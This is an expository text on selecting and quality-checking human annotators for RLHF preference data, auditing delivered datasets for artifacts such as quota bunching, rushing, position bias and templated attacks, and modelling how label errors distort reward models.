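Anthropic selected workers for its 2022 data through something much like an informal trial batch. Bai and colleagues invited US workers with Master status to talk to the models. They had also tried the general and international worker population, but judged from spot checks that the quality was considerably lower. They then assessed the most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80 percent of the data, mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. Those who did well joined a list of "select" workers, with a shared Slack channel for reporting problems. The researchers vetted people from Upwork in a similarly light way and banned a small number of workers for very poor data.

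The researchers selected workers on their writing rather than their preference labels. Writing was much easier to check, and they conjectured that people who write well and hold interesting conversations also judge answers well. That is a reasonable guess, but writing and choosing compete for the same time. A worker who learns that her messages get her selected can polish them and still pick a reply at a glance. The researchers also evaluated only workers who had already produced a lot.

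The 63 percent agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers doesn't show whether the conjecture was right, because the researchers didn't compare the labels of better and worse writers. Their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, which suggests that some of the workers' errors were random and averaged out in training. But Bai and colleagues noticed that workers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work, so the workers had other errors in common.

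OpenAI chose annotators for InstructGPT partly by checking their labels. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) lists four criteria. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and the researchers compared both with their own labels. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7, and said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech. The cutoffs were 75 percent agreement and a writing score of 6, but the researchers applied them loosely and made the final choice by judgment.

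This makes it hard to compare agreement between the two projects. OpenAI admitted people partly because they agreed with its researchers, so high agreement afterward partly reflects that selection. Anthropic's 63 percent comes from workers it had not selected for agreement.

Meta set a stricter standard. *Llama 2* (2023) describes four tests, the first of which took 50 minutes and covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing. The second had 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking and writing, and candidates needed 80 percent agreement with Meta's criteria to pass. In the third, they graded and ranked answers to 31 questions and had to match the team's preferences on more than 26. In the last, they had to write responses to at least six prompts.

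Less is public about current practice at the large developers. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed the documentation of six model families and found no further information on hiring annotators for GPT-4 and later OpenAI models. For Claude 3, Anthropic said that data work platforms engage and manage the workers, so those platforms presumably do much of the screening.

Academic projects give some idea of what those vendors offer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) recruited 424 fact checkers from Prolific's "AI taskers", people the platform has already qualified to evaluate models. The researchers also required an approval rate of at least 80 percent, disabled copy and paste, and included three attention checks. Only four people failed the checks, which could mean either that the pool was excellent or that the checks were easy.

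### Gold questions

Since effort can fall after admission, many projects keep testing people while they work. The simplest check is an item that states which answer to click. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) put three such items in every bundle of 30 posts and discarded any bundle in which the participant failed two. These items catch people who don't read, but an annotator can spot the instruction, follow it and go back to guessing. A gold question looks like ordinary work, so the annotator has to do the task to pass.

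Repeated checks need more lenient rules than a single entry test. Suppose a vendor hides ten gold questions in each week's work and dismisses anyone who gets fewer than eight right. A careful annotator with 85 percent accuracy has an 18 percent chance of failing each week, so only 45 percent of such annotators remain after four weeks. If the vendor instead pools the month's 40 answers and requires 30 correct, it keeps 97 percent of them and only 3.5 percent of the careless ones. However, the careless annotators then stay for a month.

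A fixed limit on failures also puts the annotators who do the most work at the greatest risk of removal, because they face the most checks. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which describes a large multilingual preference dataset, reports removing annotators who failed its tests two or more times. Under such a rule, a conscientious annotator who fails 2 percent of checks has a 60 percent chance of being removed by her hundredth check.

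Annotators can also identify gold questions by comparing notes. Good gold questions are expensive, so vendors reuse them. If each annotator labels 90 ordinary pairs from a stock of 100,000 and ten gold questions from a stock of 50, two annotators will have an average of two gold questions in common but only 0.08 ordinary pairs. About 96 percent of the pairs they share are therefore gold, and they can pass those answers to colleagues and rush everything else. With a stock of 1,000 gold questions, that share drops to 55 percent. Alessandro Checco, Jo Bates and Gianluca Demartini described a similar attack in 2018, in which colluding workers exploit the small size of the gold set.

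Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, examine a subtler form of adaptation that requires no cheating. They model an annotator who chooses how hard to work, knowing that the company will pay a bonus if her estimated quality passes a test. She dislikes both effort and uncertain pay. More gold questions make the estimate more precise, which should help the company, but they also make it safer for her to work only slightly above the pass mark.

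With the 75 percent pass mark from the earlier example and 40 gold questions, an annotator with 85 percent accuracy passes 97 percent of the time. With 400 questions, she could let her accuracy slip to 80 percent and still pass more than 99 percent of the time. The company would have to raise the mark or change the bonus as it added questions. In the model, uncertainty about the bonus shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), where *n* is the number of gold questions, whereas it would shrink exponentially if effort stayed fixed.

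Liu and colleagues draw two rules from the model: gold questions should have clear answers, and they should look like the rest of the work. To find candidates cheaply, they use an existing reward model and take the pairs on which it is most confident. For the tenth of pairs with the highest confidence, the reward model's choice matched the recorded label more than 90 percent of the time in most of the six datasets they examined.

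They then ran an experiment with 90 people on Prolific. Each person saw nine pairs of answers and chose the safer answer in each pair. Two of the pairs were gold questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. Half of the participants saw ordinary-looking gold questions, while the other half saw the same two pairs with an added line stating which answer to choose.

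| Kind of check | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, passed both checks | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, failed a check | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Questions with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The result is in the expected direction, but with 45 people per group and seven scored answers each, chance could easily produce a four-point difference between the gaps. The experiment also lacked a group without gold questions or a bonus, so it can't show that either made anyone work harder, only that those who passed did somewhat better on the other questions.

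The two rules also conflict. Annotators can recognize a pair with an obvious answer, so they may learn to take care over the easy comparisons and guess on the close ones. If the reward model that selects the questions is biased toward long answers, the gold set may also reward annotators who share that bias. Liu and colleagues suggest having human experts filter the candidates, which would help with this bias.

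### Checking annotators against themselves

Many preference pairs have no correct answer, which is a problem for any method that needs one. In a companion paper, *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose showing annotators some pairs twice and checking whether they choose the same answer both times.

Their model supposes that an annotator treats a share η of her pairs carefully and flips a coin for the others. Whether the company compares her labels with an expert's or with her own earlier ones, the chance of a match is

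(1 + *c*η) / 2,

where *c* measures how informative the check is. If *c* is zero, careful and careless people match equally often and the check is useless. For an expert check, *c* is the average over all pairs of 4(*p* − ½)(*p*ₑ − ½). Here *p* is the chance that a careful annotator prefers the first answer, and *p*ₑ is the chance that the expert does. For a repeated pair, *c* is 1 − δ, where δ is the chance that even a careful person ends up guessing the second time.

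If careful annotators and experts both split 60 to 40 on every pair, *c* is 0.04. A fully careful annotator then matches the expert 52 percent of the time, while a coin flipper does so 50 percent of the time. Telling them apart with a 5 percent risk of error either way would take nearly 7,000 checks. If δ is 0.02, the careful annotator matches herself 99 percent of the time and the coin flipper still does so only 50 percent of the time, so a few checks are enough.

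Real datasets contain both clear and close pairs. Liu and colleagues estimated how people would split on the pairs in four datasets, using reward models or recorded preference probabilities. They calculated that an expert would need to check between 100 and 500 labels per annotator on three of the datasets, and far fewer on the fourth, where most preferences were clear. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, an expert who reviews her work weekly could have to redo a tenth to a half of it. A developer with enough experts to do that could have them label the data instead.

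The paper also compares a bonus for reaching a set consistency score with graduated pay, which rises steadily with the share of repeated pairs that match. In the model, graduated pay approaches the ideal arrangement faster as checks accumulate. Once there are many checks, quadrupling their number cuts the shortfall from that ideal to about a quarter with graduated pay, but only to about 44 percent with the bonus. This is a theoretical argument against the all-or-nothing thresholds that vendors like, although the gold-question paper adds that graduated pay gives the company less exact control over how hard people work.

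These results assume that the number of labels is fixed and that careless people choose at random. The first assumption leaves out the main temptation of a piece rate, which is to finish sooner and start another batch. The second leaves out people who follow a simple rule. Someone who always picks the longer answer would match herself every time and collect the full bonus, as would someone who has a chatbot apply the same rule. Repeating pairs with the order swapped exposes a person who always clicks on the left, but not one who always prefers length. The check is therefore better at finding random error than shared shortcuts.

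The evidence for the method comes from calculations and simulations. Liu and colleagues didn't test it on paid annotators, who might remember their first choice or notice the repeats and keep notes.

### Removing people who disagree

A screening test based on agreement with the team can remove people who are careful but have different values. Meta's third test, which required at least 27 matching answers out of 31, shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose all applicants are careful, but 80 percent share the team's taste and match its choices on 90 percent of questions, while the other 20 percent prefer blunter answers and match on 80 percent. If each question is an independent trial, 81 percent of the first group pass, but only 23 percent of the second group do. People who prefer blunt answers then make up about 7 percent of those admitted, compared with 20 percent of applicants. The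 team would see high agreement and might mistake it for high quality.

Whether an entry test should select for agreement depends on the annotators' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority to decide how a system should behave, because they represent the people it affects. Testing annotators against the designers' labels suits the first role. Agreement among annotators is also a sensible check when the question has a factual answer. But if the aim is to learn what a population prefers, or to let it decide, disagreement is part of the result and the test should not remove it.

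On this view, OpenAI and Meta could defend selecting annotators for agreement if the goal was to apply the company's policy. They would have had much less reason to describe the results as what people in general prefer. Coyne recommends splitting the work by the kind of judgment it requires. For example, one set of annotators might check facts against strict gold labels while a representative sample decides matters of taste.

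Consistency checks can also change the results. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. They regard much of the removed data as noise that happened to lean in one direction. But people may also answer inconsistently because they find a question difficult or see merit on both sides. With effects this large, developers should at least look at who is being removed before trusting the filtered data.

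Some projects try to separate careless disagreement from considered disagreement. For *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a dataset of safety ratings for AI-generated images, the researchers used automatic flags only to choose which raters to review more closely. One flag marked anyone who chose "Not harmful" more than 35 times, because a person who clicked that option throughout could pass the other checks. It would also mark someone who sincerely found few images harmful. Reviewers therefore looked at timing, contradictions and written comments before deciding whether to keep a rater's data, and a thoughtful comment could be enough to keep it.

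*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* asked for written reasons on 28 percent of annotations and removed people whose reasons were repeatedly poor, copied or apparently written by AI. Giving reasons makes it easier for annotators to defend an unusual preference, but it also favors fluent writers, and reviewers may find an argument more convincing when they already agree with it.

Most published datasets include too little information for outsiders to judge any of this. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found that about half either didn't report their quality checks or described them unclearly. According to the survey, high-quality work can also show high disagreement when a project asks for annotators' own opinions.

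A developer can reduce the risk of rejecting people for their values by basing gold questions on things that values hardly affect, such as whether an answer contains a planted arithmetic error or ignores the user's request. It can also measure the effect of the test by paying a random sample of rejected workers to label the same pairs as those who passed. If the rejected workers choose almost at random, the test is removing careless people, but if they agree with one another and give sensible reasons for choosing differently from those who passed, it is excluding people who hold a particular point of view.

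## Finding the artifacts in a delivered dataset

Once a vendor has delivered the data, the developer can no longer change the pay, deadlines or entry test, but can still search the files for their traces. The audit described here has six steps, and the evidence for them is uneven. The first comes from tax economics, several others rest on studies of ordinary text or video labeling, and only a few researchers have tried such checks on preference pairs.

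### Records to ask for

An auditor needs more than the prompts, responses and labels.

| Record | What it is needed for |
|---|---|
| Annotator identifier | Comparing people with one another and with themselves |
| Opening and submission time of each task | Checking speed against the amount of text |
| Order of tasks, including other projects | Before-and-after comparisons and runs of one answer |
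| Screen position of each response | Testing for position preference |
| Pay schedule, with all quotas and changes | Knowing where to look for bunching |
| Dates of entry tests and promotions | Comparing work on either side of a gate |
| Rejected work and removed annotators | Checking whom the vendor's filters excluded |

According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, outside researchers often lack detailed routing logs, which show who worked on what. A vendor may have an annotator label violent content in the morning and compare chatbot answers in the afternoon. If the morning's work exhausts her, her afternoon labels may change, and nothing in the preference file would explain why. Eckman and colleagues recommend recording how confident annotators are and how they revise their answers.

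*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports removing more than 350 annotators who failed several quality or performance checks. Unless the dataset includes their work, an auditor can't tell whether the checks excluded anyone merely for unusual tastes.

The developer should ask for these records before signing the contract, because some of them can't be recovered later. For example, many preference files store the two responses as "chosen" and "rejected". If nobody saved which one appeared first on the screen, the developer can't test for position preference.

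### Step 1: Look for bunching at the thresholds

An auditor can use the pay schedule to decide where to look for artifacts. If annotators earned a bonus for completing 20 tasks, the auditor counts how many people completed 18, 19, 20 and so on, and checks whether unusually many stopped at 20.

Economists have a standard way to measure an excess of people at a threshold. Emmanuel Saez used it in 2010 to measure how people adjust their earnings to tax thresholds, and it has since spread to other fields, as Kleven describes in *Bunching* (2016). The World Bank's beginner's guide, *Ready, Set, Bunch!*, explains the procedure. The researcher marks a window around the threshold, where people may have changed their behavior because of it. She then fits a smooth curve, usually a polynomial, to the counts outside the window and extends it across the window. The curve estimates how many people would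 have stopped at each point without the threshold, and the excess is the actual count minus that estimate.

In an invented example, the quota is 20 tasks. The auditor leaves out the counts for 15 to 20 tasks and fits a curve to the rest. The curve falls by one person for each additional task.

| Tasks completed | Actual number of people | Number predicted by the curve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
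| 10–14 | 88 | 90 | −2 |
| 15–19 | 31 | 65 | −34 |
| 20 | 46 | 10 | +36 |
| 21–25 | 33 | 35 | −2 |

The excess at 20 is 36 people, or 3.6 times the predicted number. If the curve is right, chance would move a count of 10 up or down by about three, so it can't plausibly explain 46. The shortfall of 34 just below the quota suggests that most of the extra people would probably have stopped after 15 to 19 tasks but kept going to get the bonus. These 36 people supplied 720 labels, though the quota may have added only about 100 of them, since each person did perhaps three extra tasks.

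The location of the shortfall helps identify the cause. A quota of 20 tasks leads people who would have stopped earlier to continue to 20, so the shortfall is below the peak. A cap of 20 tasks would also produce a peak at 20, but the shortfall would be above it. If workers were aiming for a round sum of money, some might stop earlier than they otherwise would and others later, leaving smaller gaps on both sides.

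The method assumes that people move in one direction and only from nearby. In the earlier example of a $10 bonus at 100 tasks, tired workers would continue from as far back as task 81, so a window of five tasks would be much too narrow. The auditor would fit the curve to counts that the bonus had already reduced, and so overestimate the excess.

The other assumption is that the counts would have been smooth without the quota. The World Bank guide calls this a fairly strong assumption and notes that researchers usually try several windows and curves to see whether the result holds. A comparison group is a better check. In Saez's data, self-employed people bunched at a tax threshold but wage earners did not. An auditor can similarly compare piece-rate and hourly annotators on the same project. If both groups bunch at 20, the bonus is probably not the reason.

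When tasks come in sets, the auditor should count sets instead of tasks. If annotators in the example had to work in sets of five, nobody could stop at 17 or 18. The auditor should then expect between 40 and 60 people to stop at exactly 20, depending on whether they finished or abandoned their last set, so the 46 would be unremarkable. She should check whether too many people stopped at four sets compared with three or five.

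Fifty annotators followed for ten weeks under a weekly quota give 500 weekly totals, but these aren't independent, because a person who likes to stop at 20 will do so repeatedly. Marx (2018), in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, found that standard methods detected bunching too often in simulations based on household incomes, which are similar from one year to the next. Calculating the margin of error by resampling whole annotators instead of separate weeks helps reduce false certainty, although it doesn't remove every bias.

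Bunching is evidence that people responded to the quota, not that they labeled badly. No published study appears to have tested whether annotators who bunch produce worse preference labels, and the phone-app experiment described earlier found no clear loss of accuracy under a quota. An auditor can extend the method to estimate how the people who bunch labeled. Suppose the 46 people at the quota chose the longer response in 61 percent of pairs, and the trend among people outside the window suggests 55 percent for the ten who would have stopped there anyway. The other 36 must then have chosen it in about 63 percent, since (46 × 61 − 10 × 55) / 36 ≈ 63.

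This step misses anyone who rushed toward the quota but would have passed it anyway. It also needs enough people to draw a curve, so it doesn't work for a project with a dozen specialists.

### Step 2: Compare each person before and after the threshold

The auditor then checks whether labels changed once the bonus was secure. For each annotator, she takes the last 20 labels before the bonus threshold and the first 20 after it. She compares the two sets on a measure such as how often the annotator chose the longer response or agreed with others on shared pairs. Because each annotator is compared only with their own earlier labels, stable differences in taste between annotators don't affect the result.

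But labels also drift without a quota. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The university paid them by the hour. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, their agreement fell from 92 in the first batch to 60 in the seventh. It dropped most sharply between the fourth and fifth batches, and the fifth coincided with tests and assignment deadlines. If a bonus had ended with the fourth batch, an auditor might easily have blamed the drop on the loss of the bonus.

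Annotators can also improve as they work. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) separates an early phase from a late one because annotators need time to learn a task. *Much Ado About Time* (2016), a study of video labeling, reports that workers improved as they got used to the job. Eckman and colleagues also point to research in which the order of items influenced the labels.

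A control group helps separate these effects from the quota. Suppose 100 annotators choose the longer response in 62 percent of pairs just before a bonus and 55 percent just after it. Another 100, who have no bonus at that point, go from 60 to 57 percent. The estimated effect of the bonus is the difference between the two declines, or four points. With 20 labels per person on each side, the standard error of that estimate is about 2.2 points, even if the labels are independent. The difference could therefore be due to chance, and the auditor would want several times as many labels.

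The same comparison works for an entry test, but it often gives a false alarm. Suppose careful annotators are right 85 percent of the time and must get at least eight of ten questions right to pass. Those who pass will average 89 percent on the test, because the unlucky ones have failed. Once they start work, they will average 85 percent again, so their accuracy will appear to fall by four points even though they are just as careful as before.

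This step's biggest gap is people who stop at the threshold, including all 36 of the extra people at 20 in the bunching example, because they have no later labels. For them, the auditor can only compare their last few labels with their earlier ones and check whether hourly annotators changed in the same way over the same stretch of tasks. She will also miss anyone who rushed from beginning to end. No one seems to have published a test of this comparison, or of bunching, on preference data with a known quota.

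### Step 3: Compare the time taken with the amount of text

At the average reading speed used earlier, a 450-word pair takes almost two minutes to read. An annotator who submits a label after ten seconds has had time to read about 40 words.

People often judge a response without finishing it. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) recorded how 300 people on Prolific read pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The screen blurred the text, and participants uncovered it with the mouse as they read. They lingered on only about 55 percent of the words in the responses, partly because readers pass quickly over words such as "the". They skipped more toward the end, especially in the responses they rejected.

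Skimming did not predict disagreement. Annotators who agreed with each other had read 58 percent of the words, and those who disagreed had read 57 percent. Those who disagreed also read a little more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. Before the analysis, de Langis and colleagues removed the 1.9 percent of trials in which someone had read less than a tenth of the words. Their findings therefore support tolerating ordinary skimming but don't apply to the ten-second label, which falls in the range they removed.

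Speed was also a weak warning sign in studies of other tasks. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) found that about a third of one group of Mechanical Turk workers spent less than 30 seconds on an item. The researchers doubted that such workers could produce decent labels, but that was more a judgment about plausibility than a measurement. In *Much Ado About Time*, the correlation between a worker's time and the share of the correct items that she found was 0.227, so time accounted for about 5 percent of the variation. The correlation between her time and the share of her marked items that were correct was 0.036. Abdulmumin and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between speed and agreement, although their students more than doubled their pace during the project.

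One reason is that people decide quickly when the choice is easy. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a model from psychology in which evidence accumulates, with random fluctuations, until it reaches one of two limits and the person chooses. The speed of the drift toward a limit is the difference μ between the two responses' scores. The chance of choosing the better response is

1 / (1 + e^(−2μ)),

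which is the Bradley–Terry formula with a different scale. In the same model, the average decision takes tanh(μ)/μ times as long as a decision between equally good responses, where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. If the gap is large enough for 88 percent of choices to favor the better response, the decision takes 76 percent as long as a tie. At 98 percent, it takes 48 percent as long. These times exclude reading, but they show why a strict cutoff would remove many of the clearest and most reliable labels.

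People also differ greatly in speed. In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (2023), annotators took between 50 and 200 minutes for the same kind of task. A single time cutoff for everyone would mostly flag people who naturally work fast.

The remedy is to compare the time spent on each label with the same person's times on texts of similar length. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) did this with MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 preference pairs. It used the times to rank preferences by strength, treating faster choices as stronger, and trained reward models on the rankings. These models scored 47.2 percent on a standard benchmark, compared with 47.7 percent for models trained on random rankings and 52.6 percent for ordinary training without rankings. Even with these adjustments, time wasn't informative in this dataset. But the recorded times also included answering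 extra questions and writing justifications, and simpler tasks might give a clearer signal.

Labeling speed is most useful when combined with the annotator's choices. An auditor can flag labels made too quickly for the annotator to have read even a tenth of the text, then check which responses those labels favored. If an annotator picks the longer response in 75 percent of her flagged labels and 55 percent of the others, she may be judging by length when she hurries. The auditor should also check how slower annotators labeled the same pairs, since the flagged pairs may have been easy ones in which the longer response was better.

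The timing check misses anyone who waits before clicking, including people who have a chatbot do the work. If the file contains only submission times, a rushed label submitted after a break can look slow.

Timestamps can also reveal possible copying. In the Setswana project, agreement was 0.98 out of 1 on the 901 tweets that all three students labeled within the same minute, but 0.65 on tweets they labeled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute the difference to a shared context and recommend scheduling annotators close together. The software hid the students' labels from one another, but students working at the same time could still talk. Before treating the high agreement as a sign of quality, an auditor who found this pattern should ask whether the annotators talked.

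### Step 4: Test for position preference and long runs

If the software shuffled the responses, an annotator who reads them should choose the first one about half the time, whatever her preferences. Suppose an annotator chose the first response in 62 of 80 pairs. The number expected by chance is 40, with a standard error of √(80 × ½ × ½) ≈ 4.5, so her total is 4.9 standard errors above the expected number.

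If the annotator automatically clicks the first response in a share *s* of pairs and splits the rest evenly, she will choose the first response in ½ + *s*/2 of all pairs. She chose it in 77.5 percent, so *s* would be about 55 percent, and more than half of her labels may have nothing to do with the text.

Checking for position bias needs less outside evidence than most of the other checks, because random placement guarantees that position is unrelated to quality. The auditor must allow for the number of annotators she tests. Among 1,000 honest annotators with 80 labels each, more than 50 will be at least two standard errors from an even split, but the chance that any of them will have a split as uneven as 62 to 18 is less than one in a thousand.

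The test can give a false alarm if the shuffling failed or if one model's answers always appeared first. It also misses moderate habits. Someone who automatically clicks the first response in a fifth of pairs would choose it about 48 times in 80, only 1.8 standard errors above chance. Overall averages are even less sensitive. De Langis and colleagues found no general preference for either position, but people who favor the left and people who favor the right would cancel out in an overall average.

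Long runs of one answer are another sign that someone has stopped reading. With shuffled responses, about 9 percent of honest annotators will choose the same position 10 times in a row at some point in 100 labels, but fewer than one in 10,000 will do so 20 times in a row. An auditor should therefore investigate runs of 20 but not runs of 10.

Runs are harder to interpret when the answer is a category instead of a position. In the Setswana project, the average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 tweets at the start to between 1.7 and 1.9 near the end. Two of the three students showed a consistent increase, and long runs became more common as agreement fell. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as labeling on autopilot. But the dataset contains mostly neutral and negative tweets, and that mixture would produce runs averaging about 1.6 even in random order. A batch with more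 negative tweets than usual would lengthen the runs even if everyone read carefully. The fall in agreement makes autopilot more plausible, but three annotators are too few to confirm it.

An annotator who always picks the longer response without considering the content will pass both tests, because the software shuffles the responses and her choices will vary between left and right.

### Step 5: Find near-duplicates and templates

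Annotators also write prompts, attacks and justifications, which an auditor can search for repetition. The simplest method compares short sequences of words. Take two attacks built from the template that Anthropic's researchers noticed:

- tell me an insulting term for lawyers that starts with a B
- tell me an insulting term for dentists that starts with a C

Each attack has 12 words and therefore ten overlapping three-word sequences, such as "tell me an" and "me an insulting". The two attacks share six of these sequences and have 14 distinct ones in total, so their similarity is 6/14, or 43 percent. If only the letter changes, the similarity is 9/11, or 82 percent. Two attacks written independently would usually share few or no three-word sequences.

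This method misses rewordings. Some of these can be caught by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Ghafouri and colleagues used embeddings to find repeated questions in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. They required a similarity of 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where annotators never saw identical prompts. Embeddings also group different attacks on the same theme, so they are better for finding paraphrases than for finding templates.

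The auditor should first compare attacks within each annotator's work, where a template is easiest to see. This also requires far fewer comparisons, since Anthropic's 38,961 attacks form about 759 million possible pairs, while the attacks of someone who wrote 620 form only about 192,000. Comparing different annotators' work can then uncover phrases that workers shared on a forum or one person using two accounts. The auditor should compare only the human side of each conversation, because chatbots often refuse in nearly identical words, which would make unrelated attacks look alike.

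Once the program has grouped the near-duplicates, the auditor can report how many distinct ideas each person contributed. An annotator whose 620 attacks fall into 40 groups has supplied much less variety than 620 separate ideas would. The auditor can also check whether an annotator's attacks become more alike as the annotator nears a quota and more varied after it. If they do, the quota is a more likely cause of the repetition than a lack of ideas.

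Little evidence shows that templates come with bad labels. Ganguli and colleagues describe the template attacks as low-quality data, but they didn't compare their preference labels with other labels. A worker who uses a template could still choose correctly between two replies. The known problem with templates is that they make the data redundant. Copied justifications are more suspicious, because a reason that fits any pair of replies suggests that the annotator didn't examine the pair being judged.

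False alarms include common greetings, prompts that the developer assigned, and deliberate experiments that vary one word at a time. The method misses templates that a chatbot has reworded thoroughly, and it doesn't work when annotators only click.

### Step 6: Repeat some items

The last step is the consistency check described earlier, in which annotators judge the same item twice. If a dataset contains no repeats, the auditor can ask the vendor to send each annotator some of her old pairs with the positions swapped, after enough time has passed for her to forget them.

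Some datasets contain accidental repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in PRISM where one person had rated the same or nearly the same exchange more than once, and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in a fifth of them. In PluriHarms, the figure was 36 percent of 673 cases, but some of those prompts differed in how harmful they were, so different scores were justified. For the prompts with equivalent meanings, the share was 29 percent. One annotator gave a request for dangerous changes to a nuclear reactor's controls a harm score of 100 and a reworded version 0.

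Inconsistency isn't proof of carelessness. Ghafouri and colleagues report that it persisted among annotators who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear items. Age, politics and other personal characteristics explained almost none of it. In PRISM, the typical annotator gave conflicting scores in more than half of her similar pairs. The overall figure is much lower, presumably because a few people with many repeated pairs were fairly consistent. If the typical annotator is this inconsistent, a strict cutoff would remove much of the workforce, and the cause may be the rating scale or the question.

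Reliability checks produce more false alarms for annotators with few labels. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimated a reliability score for each annotator in two preference datasets. The extremely low scores belonged mainly to people with very few labels, whose estimates were unstable. Checks based on repeated items have the same problem. A careful person who matches her earlier choice 90 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance of matching on two or fewer of four repeats. With 20 repeats, her chance of matching on half or fewer is below one in 100,000.

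Repeated items miss differences in interpretation as well as annotators who always choose the longer response. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may be perfectly consistent while answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews or comparisons across groups to find such cases.

### What the public red-teaming file allows

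Anthropic's red-teaming file is a useful test of how well an outsider can find these artifacts. Besides the worker number and platform label mentioned earlier, each record contains the transcript, the worker's plan, the worker's rating of their own success, the model's type and size, and automatic harmlessness scores. The datasheet lists no timestamps, task order or screen positions.

| Step | Possible with the public file? |
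|---|---|
| 1. Bunching | Partly, by counting sets of five |
| 2. Before and after | No, because the order of tasks is missing |
| 3. Time and text length | No |
| 4. Position and runs | No |
| 5. Duplicates and templates | Yes |
| 6. Repeated items | Only roughly |

To find bunching, the auditor would divide each worker's total by five and look for peaks in the number of completed sets. Privacy filtering makes these peaks harder to see because it lowers some workers' totals. Ganguli and colleagues removed every record in which a program detected something like an address, a phone number or a social security number, including details that the model had invented. If the filter removed 2 percent of records at random, a worker with 20 attacks would have a one-in-three chance of losing at least one and appearing to have stopped at 19 or fewer. The removals also weren't random, since one cluster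 of 916 attacks specifically sought personal information, and workers who favored that approach probably lost more records.

Mechanical Turk workers earned nothing for an unfinished set of five, so any of their totals that aren't multiples of five give a rough idea of how much is missing. The published total of 38,961 isn't a multiple of five either. The worker numbers run from 0 to 318, which allows for only 319 people, although 324 took part.

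Even a clear peak would be hard to interpret, because Anthropic announced no quota above the set of five. An analyst can count the turns per conversation from the transcripts, but most conversations have four turns or fewer, which leaves too few points to fit a smooth curve.

The file is most useful for detecting templates. An auditor can compare each worker's opening messages and plans, count the groups of near-duplicates and work out what share of the attacks they account for, a figure that Ganguli and colleagues didn't report. That share would be a minimum, because the filter may have removed some of the repeated attacks. However, the file doesn't number the sets, so nobody can check the researchers' statement that workers typically spread the five conversations of a set over five topics.

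Comparing one worker's ratings of near-identical attacks is only a rough test of her consistency. She rates how well each attack worked, and she may have faced a different model each time, so two different ratings can both be right. The harmlessness scores aren't an independent check, because they come from a reward model that Anthropic trained on these workers' choices, and the scores may share the workers' biases. Three reviewers also rated the success of 1,000 attacks, but the datasheet lists only topic tags for those attacks.

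The file also lacks the choices that matter most for training, since the datasheet doesn't list the reply the worker rejected at each turn. Anthropic released preference pairs separately, and an auditor could try to match them to these transcripts by their wording. That might link some choices to worker numbers, but it wouldn't recover the times, the order of tasks or the replies' positions on the screen.

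## What the artifacts do to a reward model

Suppose a fifth of a dataset's labels came from people who didn't read the responses. The harm to the reward model depends on how those people chose. If they chose at random, the model learns the right preferences too weakly, but if they all picked the longer response, it learns to reward length itself.

### Random errors

Suppose careful annotators prefer response A to response B with probability *p*, and random slips reverse a share *e* of the labels. A's recorded wins are the labels that favored A and survived, plus the labels that favored B and got reversed:

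(1 − *e*)*p* + *e*(1 − *p*) = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*.

With *e* = 0.2, a true preference of 0.80 appears in the data as 0.68. The score gap in the Bradley–Terry model is the log of the odds, so it shrinks from log(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 to log(0.68/0.32) = 0.75.

As long as fewer than half of the labels flip, A still scores higher than B, a stronger true preference still produces a stronger recorded one, and a tie stays a tie. But score gaps shrink, and they shrink proportionally more for clear preferences. A preference of 0.60 keeps about 60 percent of its score gap, while one of 0.95 keeps 41 percent.

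An annotator who guesses is wrong half the time, so an error rate *e* of 0.2 means guessing on 40 percent of the labels. In their work on consistency checks, Liu and colleagues assume that guessing is equally common on all pairs. If annotators make more errors on difficult pairs, the model can misjudge which preferences are stronger. A 90 percent preference with a 30 percent error rate looks like 66 percent, while a 75 percent preference with a 5 percent error rate looks like 72.5 percent. The stronger preference then appears weaker, though neither changes direction.

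### A shared shortcut

Now suppose that a share *b* of the labels always goes to the longer response. If careful annotators would prefer that response with probability *p*, its recorded share is

(1 − *b*)*p* + *b*.

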